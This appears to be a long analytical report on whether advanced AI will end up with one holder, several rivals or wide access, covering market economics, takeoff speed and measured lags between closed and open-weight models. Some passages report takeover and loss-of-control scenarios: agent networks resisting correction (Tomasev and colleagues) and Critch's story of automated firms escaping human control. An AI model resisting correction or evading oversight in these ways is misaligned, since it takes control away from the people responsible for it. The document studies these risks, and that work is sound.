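### Misuse and the time to adapt

The danger of misuse is a reason to doubt that access will be wide, as well as an argument against allowing it. Governments that expect attacks may block the release of the most capable models, and a severe enough attack would make them much more likely to do so.

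The usual reply is that society can adapt during the lag. The biggest spenders normally reach a dangerous capability first, so Pilz and colleagues suggest that they could use it for defence before it spreads, for example by finding and fixing software flaws that weaker models could later exploit. This works only if the developer notices the danger, and some capabilities may become apparent only after release.

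Kapoor and Narayanan see software security as an encouraging precedent. For years, tools that anyone can download have found software flaws faster than people can. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers once took down leading shopping and search sites. They also admit that schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences, and that the US government is not good at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

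A few months may be too short for institutions like these. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public and revealed the flaws they repaired. Even when defenders find a flaw first, attackers can still use it if exploiting it takes less time than installing the repair.

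Biology could be harder still. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good AI might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker AI. Kapoor and Narayanan would put the defences outside the AI. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders, and governments can track dangerous supplies. These measures also help against attackers who do not use AI.

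Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to develop such defences deliberately. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", short for defensive or decentralised acceleration, among other things. It would speed up technologies that protect people without making them depend on a central authority, such as better air filtering, secure software and vaccines that local laboratories can make. Buterin thinks dispersed power survives best where defence is easy, because where attack is easy, people fight until the strongest rules or accept a protector who then stays in charge. For example, Switzerland's mountains helped it keep a very decentralised government, while the open Eurasian steppes favoured conquerors.

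Buterin prefers this outcome, but his predictions suggest the opposite. In *d/acc* (2025), he sees a high chance that the most powerful models will be closed. He also doubts that a balance among many superintelligent AIs would be stable, because the strongest could improve itself and pull ahead. Ethereum's experience makes him cautious too. The most popular program for running the network fell from over 70 percent of use to under 45 percent, but only because people worked to reduce its share.

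Buterin was especially persuaded by one criticism of d/acc, that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, long before the defences are ready. If liability laws proved insufficient, he would support an emergency brake that could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need weekly permission from three international bodies to keep working. The brake would not affect consumer hardware, so people could keep using any model that already ran on their own computers.

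## The case for expecting several rival holders

Several rivals will probably hold advanced AI if it costs too much for most organisations to build and improves too gradually for any one developer to leave the others behind. This also requires every developer of the best AI to keep its weights private, because a single release would give everyone else access.

### What keeps most developers out

Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that economies of scale and scope push the market for foundation models towards concentration. A foundation model is a large general model that people can adapt to many jobs. Training one costs a huge sum, but each use costs the developer fairly little, so its average cost falls as it gains customers and a newcomer with few customers starts at a disadvantage. The same model can also check computer code and plan a holiday, which saves the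 developer from training one for each purpose.

Newcomers also struggle to get compute, data and staff. Spending on compute for frontier models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Large technology companies own much of the useful data, and many websites now block everyone else's data-collecting programs (79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's). Researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, so a new company has to pay them extra to move.

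These barriers did not protect the early leader. In the first version of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek described a market that OpenAI dominated with GPT-4. They saw a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, in which one producer can supply everyone more cheaply than two could, but they allowed for a small number of producers. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three 17 months after its founding, which suggests that a new company with enough money could catch up.

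Money was enough because much of what a frontier developer needs, including ideas, staff and chips, can move between companies. Google researchers invented and published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI was the first to sell products based on it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Nvidia, with an estimated 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024, supplied all the leading developers. It also gave preferential access to newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave, to make the cloud market more competitive. A dominant supplier gains from having several buyers because a single buyer could bargain down its prices.

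Some of this movement has slowed. Developers became much more secretive after ChatGPT's success, and in October 2024 OpenAI insisted that its new investors not invest in rival companies.

### How many developers can survive

High fixed costs explain why the number of developers is small, but not whether it will be one or five. A standard economic model, which the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot devised in 1838, gives a rough answer. Suppose a monopolist would earn M a year before paying for research and training. If n equal companies share the market instead, each earns

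earnings per company = 4M ÷ (n + 1)²

This assumes identical products and demand that falls steadily as the price rises. Four companies would each earn 16 percent of M rather than 25 percent, because competition lowers prices as well as dividing the market. A company survives if its earnings cover its research and training costs. The amounts in the table are invented.

| What a monopolist would earn | Each company's research and training | Companies that can survive |
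|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $15 billion | 4 |
| $100 billion | $45 billion | 1 |
| $200 billion | $45 billion | 3 |
| $300 billion | $45 billion | 4 |

Four companies can all survive a tripling of costs if the market also triples, but only one survives if the market stays the same size. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster. They extrapolated from past spending that models would cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. That now looks too high, given how little compute most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. Experiments and failed training runs also cost money, though, so total spending could still have grown quickly.

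Cournot's model is fairly favourable to competitors. If companies instead compete only on price and customers see their AI models as interchangeable, prices fall to the cost of running the models and nobody recovers the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of late 2024 was close to this. Companies can continue for a while if investors cover the losses in the hope of monopoly profits later. Many digital platforms did this in the early 2000s, and once the losses became unsustainable, only one or a few survived in each market. AI showed signs of similar consolidation in 2024, when Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, in a $650 million licensing deal.

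People join a social network because their friends use it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up, which makes it easier for rivals to compete. Users' data does improve the model, but Korinek and Vipra say that most improvement comes from other sources. They see a bigger threat to competition if AI speeds up its own developer's research. That possibility is also the main argument for expecting a single holder.

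### Gradual takeoff

Several companies could survive commercially for years and still lose to one that made a sudden leap, but Paul Christiano doubts that such a leap will happen. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, somebody will probably build one that is almost as good. That AI will already be worth a lot of money, so many people will be working to improve it, and the next advance will be a modest step beyond what rivals have.

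Christiano expressed this as a prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in world output in history.

A takeoff lasting several years gives rivals time to see which methods work and to raise money for them. It also makes secrecy expensive for the leader, which would have to give up years of sales. People commonly assume that a gradual takeoff goes with several holders. The forum post *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world* describes how its writer believed for years in a fast takeoff "and therefore a unipolar world", before becoming at least half-persuaded that takeoff would be slow and the world multipolar.

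A gradual takeoff is a good argument against a single holder, but a weak one for expecting several holders rather than wide access, because it also gives costs time to fall and model weights time to leak. It doesn't rule out a single holder either. Growth can look smooth for the world as a whole while one company pulls away, if its rivals stay the same number of months behind as research speeds up.

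### Governments that want their own AI

Vipra and Korinek point out that the provider of a foundation model can cut off its customers at any time, which would ruin a business built on that model. A government whose army and tax office relied on a foreign model would have the same problem. Rival powers may therefore pay for their own AI even if they could buy something better from abroad. Russia, China and the European Union have already done this with satellite navigation, each building its own system even though the American Global Positioning System is free for anyone to use.

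Governments are already spending heavily on chips, the scarcest input. The United States allocated more than $50 billion to its semiconductor industry in 2022 and the European Union €43 billion in 2023, while China's latest state-backed chip fund had $47.5 billion in 2024. A government does not need to profit from its AI, so the limit on how many companies a market can support does not apply to it.

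Wanting an independent supply is not enough to get one. The European Union has money and a huge market, but in 2024 none of the top four developers was based there, and Google and Anthropic had both been late to release early models there. A government can also avoid dependence by downloading an open-weight model. The desire for independence leads to several rival holders only if governments insist on the best AI and keep it to themselves. The United States and China are much more likely to do this than a small country such as Belgium.

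### Four kinds of rivalry

Forecasts often use "multipolar" for situations that have little in common.

| Rivals | Example | What could leave a single holder |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies in one country | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Their government takes control, or one outgrows the others |
| Two national blocs | The United States and China, each with allies | One defeats the other, or they merge their projects |
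| Many states | Ten governments, each with its own AI | One gains control of the supply of chips |
| Many AI agents with different owners | Millions of agents working for people and businesses | One owner gains control of the system that coordinates them |

Several companies can compete to supply advanced AI while a single government has power over all of them. In November 2024, the four highest-ranked developers on a popular leaderboard were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Users who compared answers would have preferred the top model to the fourth only about 58 percent of the time. An American hospital could therefore choose among four close substitutes, and each company had to compete with the other three. But all four companies were American (though Google DeepMind is partly British), so the US government could in principle have ordered them all to stop serving a particular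 country.

Chinese developers ranked not far behind, so that country could have turned to them instead. If they had been two years behind, the hospital would have noticed no difference, but foreign governments would have faced one country holding all the best AI. Conversely, if the United States and China each merged their AI companies into one national project, customers in each country would face a monopoly while the world had two holders.

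*The Polarity Problem*, a draft philosophy paper, defines polarity by the number of superintelligences rather than the number of owners. By that definition, the world would be multipolar if one company ran two competing superintelligences and nobody else had any.

### General intelligence from many agents

AGI might be a network of agents rather than a single system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a "patchwork AGI", in which the agents can together do everything a person can, although none of them could do so alone. For example, an agent that receives a request for a financial report might ask a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses them, and then combine the results.

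Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks mainly because the best model is too expensive for most tasks. Businesses therefore choose cheaper models that are good enough, and developers adapt those to particular jobs. Shared technical standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, make it easier to connect agents to tools and to one another. General intelligence could then emerge gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced a better program for dividing up the work. It might go unnoticed, because tests of individual agents would not reveal it. They suggest watching for stable clusters of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone.

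Part of this argument has weakened since the paper appeared in December 2025. The paper's case for a patchwork relied partly on the gaps in each model's abilities, including most models' failure at software tasks that take people more than three hours. Leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the fewer gaps a model has, the less it needs other agents to fill them. The argument from cost has weakened less, because a company still has no reason to use the most expensive AI for simple work such as sorting its post.

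A patchwork AGI would also be hard to classify, because nobody would own the general capability even though each agent had an owner. If most of the agents ran on models from three companies, those companies could switch off much of the network, and control would be multipolar even with millions of owners. If one company ran the program that assigned the work, control might be close to centralised. Tomašev and colleagues worry that one group of agents could outcompete the rest and use its resources to resist correction. They recommend limiting how much power and compute any participant can accumulate.

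### A passing stage or a lasting balance

Even if several groups hold AGI in the year it arrives, that may not still be true 20 years later. If this arrangement had a 10 percent chance of ending each year, it would have only about a 12 percent chance of lasting two decades. A forecaster could therefore expect several holders at first and one in the end without contradiction.

People who see rivalry as a passing stage argue that each rival gets new chances every year to pull far ahead, and that only one has to succeed for the rivalry to end. Business failures and mergers could also reduce the number of rivals. Rivalry might also end by agreement. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs design a joint successor whose main purpose is to enforce a treaty between them. If the two countries controlled it jointly, they would count as one holder.

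The opposing view is that rivals restrain whoever gets ahead. Followers can pool their compute and research, governments can block mergers, and large customers can keep a second supplier in business. Nuclear weapons may also restrain the leader. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with a massive lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

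Trade could make the balance more attractive. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised AI, suggests that AI assistants could find trading partners and negotiate terms with much less effort than people can. Agents able to read each other's code might also check in advance whether the other side would keep a promise. Many deals that are now too risky or too much trouble would then become worthwhile, and each side would have more to lose from a fight. The post argues that forecasters neglect the possibility of several holders, not that it is the likelier outcome. It also notes that systems often begin dispersed, centralise to gain from scale and later disperse again as specialisation becomes more useful. If AI does the same, neither concentration nor dispersal would be permanent.

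Sceptics doubt that human cooperation is a good guide to how AIs will behave. People cooperate partly because they need one another, whereas an AI that can copy itself and do every kind of work needs partners much less. They also expect advanced technology to favour attack over defence, which would reward whoever struck first. These objections apply strongly to a world of independent superintelligences, but less so while people still control the AIs and the economy still depends on human workers, foreign factories and shared supplies of chips. Rivalry may therefore be most stable in the early years, when AI is least able to replace everyone else.

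### Failure without a culprit

Competition could also last while people lose control of it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines software that automates management. Companies that adopt it make faster decisions, so their competitors have to adopt it too. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, at a speed that regulators cannot follow. Goods become so cheap that nobody can show in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people realise that the companies are not serving human interests, society depends on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up resources such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

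In one of Critch's other versions, the software automates engineering before management, and in another the banks automate and keep up with the companies, but the result is the same. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, who still get there even if one person wanders off and someone else takes the lead. If competitive pressure works this way, fixing or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, because another company would take its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce the pressure as well as make each AI safe.

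One objection to Critch's story is that a company whose AI served its shareholders would also automate and trade quickly, but would not destroy the water they drink. The companies' true objectives in the story are opaque and nobody chose them, so part of the disaster is an ordinary failure to make AI do what its owners want. Competition can still do harm without that failure. A factory owner may profit from pollution that mostly affects other people, and a country may weaken its rules to attract business, as some do in the story. But governments have often restrained polluters, so extinction would require them to fail for much longer and with much more at stake.

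If Critch is right, the multipolar pattern could end with many systems still competing but no person or organisation controlling them.

### Racing and mutual checks

The most common fear about several holders is a race in which each cuts back on safety. Testing takes time and money, and a company that does more of it may fall behind. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AI companies are already in such a race. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar problem among AI agents. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so buyers may prefer one without them. They propose safety certificates that would let careful developers charge more.

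Making each AI safe might not be enough. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that a group of agents can misbehave even if each one follows its own rules, because they delegate work and combine their abilities. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) treats failures in how agents interact as a separate category.

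Some hope that rivals will keep one another in check. AIs of unrelated design could inspect each other's work and would be less likely to conspire against people. A reader commenting on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that if two superintelligences fought, people might decide the outcome by helping one, even if they couldn't defeat either by themselves. The reader concedes that having more AIs also makes it more likely that one of them is dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single mind, because regulators could record transactions, slow them down or halt them without understanding what each agent was thinking.

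These checks work only if the AIs are really different. A thousand agents built on one model could share a flaw, and Vipra and Korinek warn that an error in a widely used model could spread through much of the economy.

Fear of a race could also change who holds AI. Some governments might respond by merging their projects, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would enforce standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, and companies that stayed outside could lose access to lucrative markets. The cartel might prolong the multipolar pattern, since its members would stay independent and newcomers would face more obstacles. It would also give members opportunities to collude. Vipra and Korinek suggest that companies asked to evaluate one another's models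 might agree to be lenient.

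## How far behind the leaders others are

The case for a single holder depends on rivals staying behind, and the case for wide access depends on open-weight models continuing to catch up, so measurements of today's gaps are some of the best evidence available. In late 2026, the three leading companies were a few weeks apart, and most estimates put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind them. Much of the disagreement about the open-weight gap comes from differences in method.

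### The leading companies

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines ten tests into one score. In the June 2026 version, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the most weight, 20 percent, to a test of AI agents on long tasks. Other tests covered programming, banking, science questions and how often a model makes up an answer.

Google fell from first place to third in three weeks. Its Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try, ranked first on 28 October. Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis described as a small improvement on Carbon, was released on 18 November and ranked behind new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

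These dates show that Google was at most three weeks behind. No model outscored Carbon on 28 October, and Neon is better than Carbon, so the first rival as good as Neon must have joined the ranking after that date. Larger leads have not lasted long either. In June, Claude Fable 5 put Anthropic nearly five points ahead of every other developer, but by mid-July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was only one point behind it.

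Meta is further back. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 points, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2. That score does not cover Meta's stronger version, Muse Wonder Full.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, admitted in November that the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which is not Anthropic's best model. According to International Business Times UK, he expected Grok 5 to pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Opus 5.5 dates from September, so even if Musk is right, xAI will reach that level four or five months after Anthropic did, which is about the same lag as that of the best open-weight models.

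### How to measure a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score and the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

By 3 December, the same model was 93 days behind, because a lag measured this way grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. The lag is therefore smallest on the day such a model is released and largest just before the next release.

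Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier. So the United States leads in closed models but trails China by about three months in open-weight ones.

An open model's lag can be measured in time or in benchmark points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index, but scored nine points below the best closed model of the day. The nine-point gap is more useful for choosing a model to use this week. The 3.4-month lag is more useful for estimating when everyone will be able to download today's best AI, though it describes a gap that has already closed, and the next one may take longer to close.

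Points are also hard to compare over time. Mozilla described the gap as 3 percent of performance in July and put the best open model three points behind the leader at the start of September. Artificial Analysis then changed its tests and Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which left Kimi K3 nine points behind on the new tests. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap between the best closed model and the best Chinese model was 18 points by late November. The gap grew partly because American models improved and partly because Chinese models do worse on the new tests. Raschka avoided this problem by using a separate index with a common scale for old and new models.

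Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. To allow for error in the scores, it measured each day's lag from the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Epoch AI says the average would have been six months if an open model had to score strictly higher to count as having caught up.

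The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Open models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points on Epoch's index, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had been advancing by 14 points a year. At that pace, 8 points take about seven months, so an estimate of four months is fairly generous to the open models.

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was shorter, at about three months, but this does not show that the gap grew, because the earlier figure was an average over nearly three years and used a slightly different method. The October central estimate was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3, which easily includes four. Epoch AI also noted that the gap had sometimes closed completely. It rated Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B as level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, because the difference in their scores was too small to be significant. Raschka makes no allowance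 for such small differences and puts the same Llama model 71 days behind at launch.

Mozilla used a more concrete measure in September 2026, based on data from the research non-profit METR. METR records how long each task takes a person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was 8 to 12 hours for closed models, and open models reached it about 4.4 months later.

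### Public and private tests

A model can do well on a test because its developer prepared it for that test. Many popular tests have public questions, so developers can train on similar ones, or accidentally on the questions themselves.

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model was about level with American models from two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own selection, which included tests that are not public. The US government wants American AI to lead, but CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them to produce this result.

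CAISI combined the tests with a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question together. Here the students are AI models. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

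The gap was small on familiar tests and large on unfamiliar ones. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek's model scored 96 or 97 percent, within three points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models translate programs from one programming language to another, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78. (The competitions may also simply be too easy to separate two good models.)

Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may tune their models to public tests more aggressively than closed developers do. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) believes the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks but considers it naive to explain their success that way. He says their models are strong, although less robust in long sessions.

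Lambert expects a bigger problem for followers as AI moves into work such as accounting, law and healthcare. The training data for these jobs is mostly private, whereas much of the data for programming is public. The leading American companies pay huge sums for new training environments, which are simulated tasks for a model to practise on, and followers often buy them later at a steep discount. This helps followers keep up on tasks the leaders have already mastered, but not on new ones. The focus of testing shifts every 12 to 18 months, so an index may miss a new gap at first.

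### Cyber skills

Governments worry particularly about open models that can break into computer systems. In mid-2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models trail the leading ones at this. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of test. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model gets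 stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't plan far enough ahead. But a real attack is also long and has many steps, so the seven-month gap may be more relevant.

Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails the best American models depend heavily on the skill tested. On 18 July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its high ranking in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published five days later, reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the best American models gained the ability to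 run arbitrary code about 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

The same happened with GLM-5.3 in August. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* placed it roughly at the frontier on agentic coding tests, where it sometimes beat Claude Fable 5, but in October Epoch AI found it six to seven months behind on cyber skills. Epoch also found open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, so the longer lag isn't limited to cyber skills.

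For someone planning an attack, the gap may be smaller than the tests suggest. The testers who assessed Kimi K3 switched off the safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the big jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Past data can only show how long it took to close gaps that have already closed. If the leaders have just made a discovery that nobody can copy, the measured lag will still be short at first, and will grow only as months pass without an open model catching up.

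| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many tests, 2023 to 2025 | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly on private tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many tests | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 on cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
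| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on general tests | 93 days |

All of these figures leave out closed models that nobody outside the company can test, as Epoch AI and Raschka both mention. If a company finishes a model three months before releasing it, an open model that appears to be four months behind is seven months behind what the company has. Release dates are the right dates to use for judging who can use advanced AI, but not whether one company has pulled ahead, because outsiders might not notice a large lead until the company chose to show it.

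### Whether the gap will close

Mozilla's figures suggest that open models will soon catch up. By its calculation, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continue, the lag after t months will be

lag = 4.4 − t × (5.5 ÷ 3.9 − 1)

The part in brackets is 0.41, so the lag shrinks by 0.41 months every month and reaches zero after about 11 months. Mozilla's data end on 1 September 2026, so the lag reaches zero in late July 2027.

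The answer depends heavily on the doubling times. If open capability doubles every 4.5 months rather than every 3.9, the lag takes about 20 months to disappear. The formula also predicts that open models will overtake closed ones and then keep pulling further ahead. Copying the leaders can't put an open developer ahead of them, though better ideas of its own might, so the trend should weaken as the gap shrinks.

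A similar prediction has already failed. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a half-joking company blog post, drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

Cycles may describe the history better than a straight line. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. Each era began with an advance that put a closed developer ahead, and others then worked out how it was done. The time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. This suggests that followers are getting faster. But a lag that keeps halving never reaches zero, and by the time followers match the first model of an era, the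 leader usually has a better one.

Reports in late November 2026 gave a more immediate reason to doubt Mozilla's trend. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, American restrictions on chips and better defences against distillation could delay new Chinese models. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but might not until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expected to need 12 or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about mid-2027.

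If doubling the time between releases also made open capability take twice as long to double, 7.8 months instead of 3.9, the lag would grow.

| Doubling time for open models | Lag after 6 months | Lag after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 months (Mozilla's trend) | 1.9 months | None; open models slightly ahead |
| 5.5 months (same as closed models) | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 7.8 months | 6.2 months | 7.9 months |

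Slower releases would also make the lag vary more. A flagship that is two months behind when it comes out would be eight months behind just before a replacement arrives six months later, or 14 months behind if the replacement takes a year. Smaller updates and other developers' models would reduce these peaks. Z.AI, for example, released GLM-5.4 in the same week as the reports, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out between two of Moonshot's flagships.

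Tom's Hardware estimated that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. This is a guess about the future and should not be charted with Raschka's 93 days, which was measured. The accounts of delays also come from anonymous sources, and the worst of them depends on Moonshot losing all of its overseas computing.

Mozilla's trend had not clearly broken by early December. It implied a lag of about 3.2 months, close to Raschka's 93 days (about 3.1 months), although the two used different tests and the agreement could be a coincidence. Any slowdown would take time to show. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the defences against distillation to affect smaller updates first, while limits on computing would mainly delay flagship models. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would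 be critical in showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Forecasters should therefore not count on the gap closing in 2027, but it is too early to conclude that it will widen to nine months.

### What the gaps imply for the three patterns

No company appears to have the lead that the centralised pattern requires. If one of the top three built human-level AI next year and the present gaps held, the other two would probably match it within weeks. The main uncertainty is what the companies have built but not released.

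Whether the world counts as multipolar or decentralised depends on which tests are used. A forecaster who treats models less than six months apart as equal would call the world of December 2026 decentralised by Raschka's general tests, because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but multipolar by Epoch's cyber tests. The best AI for a company that wants help with ordinary programming is already close to public, even if few people have the hardware to run it themselves, but the best AI for hacking, which matters more to a government worried about cyberattacks, still belongs to a few companies.

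China's position as a rival and the public's access to good AI are currently linked, because the best-ranked Chinese model is also the best open one. If Chinese developers fell a year behind, several American companies would be alone at the frontier and everyone else would have weaker models. If Chinese developers instead caught up and stopped publishing their weights, two countries would have the best AI and the public would have less access.

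If takeoff is slow, a lag of three to eight months is short. An ability that first appeared in January would be available to download between April and September, well before most businesses or armies had reorganised around it.

A fast takeoff could make the same lag decisive. If effective capability grows sixfold a year, a three-month lead is a factor of 1.6 and an eight-month lead a factor of 3.3. If progress becomes ten times faster and the lags stay the same, the factors rise to about 90 and 150,000. The disagreement between Raschka's measurement and CAISI's makes little practical difference today, but it would then be enormous.

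Followers might fall further behind during a takeoff, though the lags could also shrink. So far, they have been able to use the leaders' models, study them and sometimes train on their outputs. But a company in the middle of a takeoff might release nothing for months, and its rivals might not know what to copy. They would also have little time to respond, since a developer that releases a flagship model every six months would get only one or two chances to catch up in a takeoff lasting eight months.

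## Whether an early lead would grow and become lasting control

The gaps between AI rivals in late 2026 are too small to give anyone lasting control. For the present race to end with one holder, the leader would have to pull away from its rivals and then turn its better AI into power that they could not take back. But a lead could grow without giving its holder much power, and a small lead might be enough if its holder used it quickly.

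### How a speed-up affects the gap

AI that helps with research widens a developer's lead only if it helps that developer more than it helps the others. Suppose two companies start level and each then improves at a steady speed. After t months, the slower one is behind by

lag = t × (1 − follower's speed ÷ leader's speed)

If two companies start level and one progresses twice as fast, the slower one is six months behind after a year. If one is only 10 percent faster, the other is about one month behind, and if both double their speed, they stay level. A large speed-up at one company therefore does not show that its lead is growing, because its rival may have sped up just as much.

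The most detailed evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine internal data and interview staff for 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR found that the trend in test scores across all of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones that were better than any the public had seen, became about twice as steep around October 2025. METR's best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from using AI in research.

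Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. METR was less sure how far the result extends. The speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the change look bigger. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure.

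Anthropic's rivals have probably sped up too. If Anthropic alone had doubled its speed in October 2025, a company that was level with it then would have been six months behind a year later. But in November 2026 OpenAI and Google were within weeks of it, at least in released models. The gap could be small because they started ahead. Anthropic's unreleased models could also be further ahead than its public ones, though OpenAI has unreleased models too.

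### What OpenAI's loss curve measures

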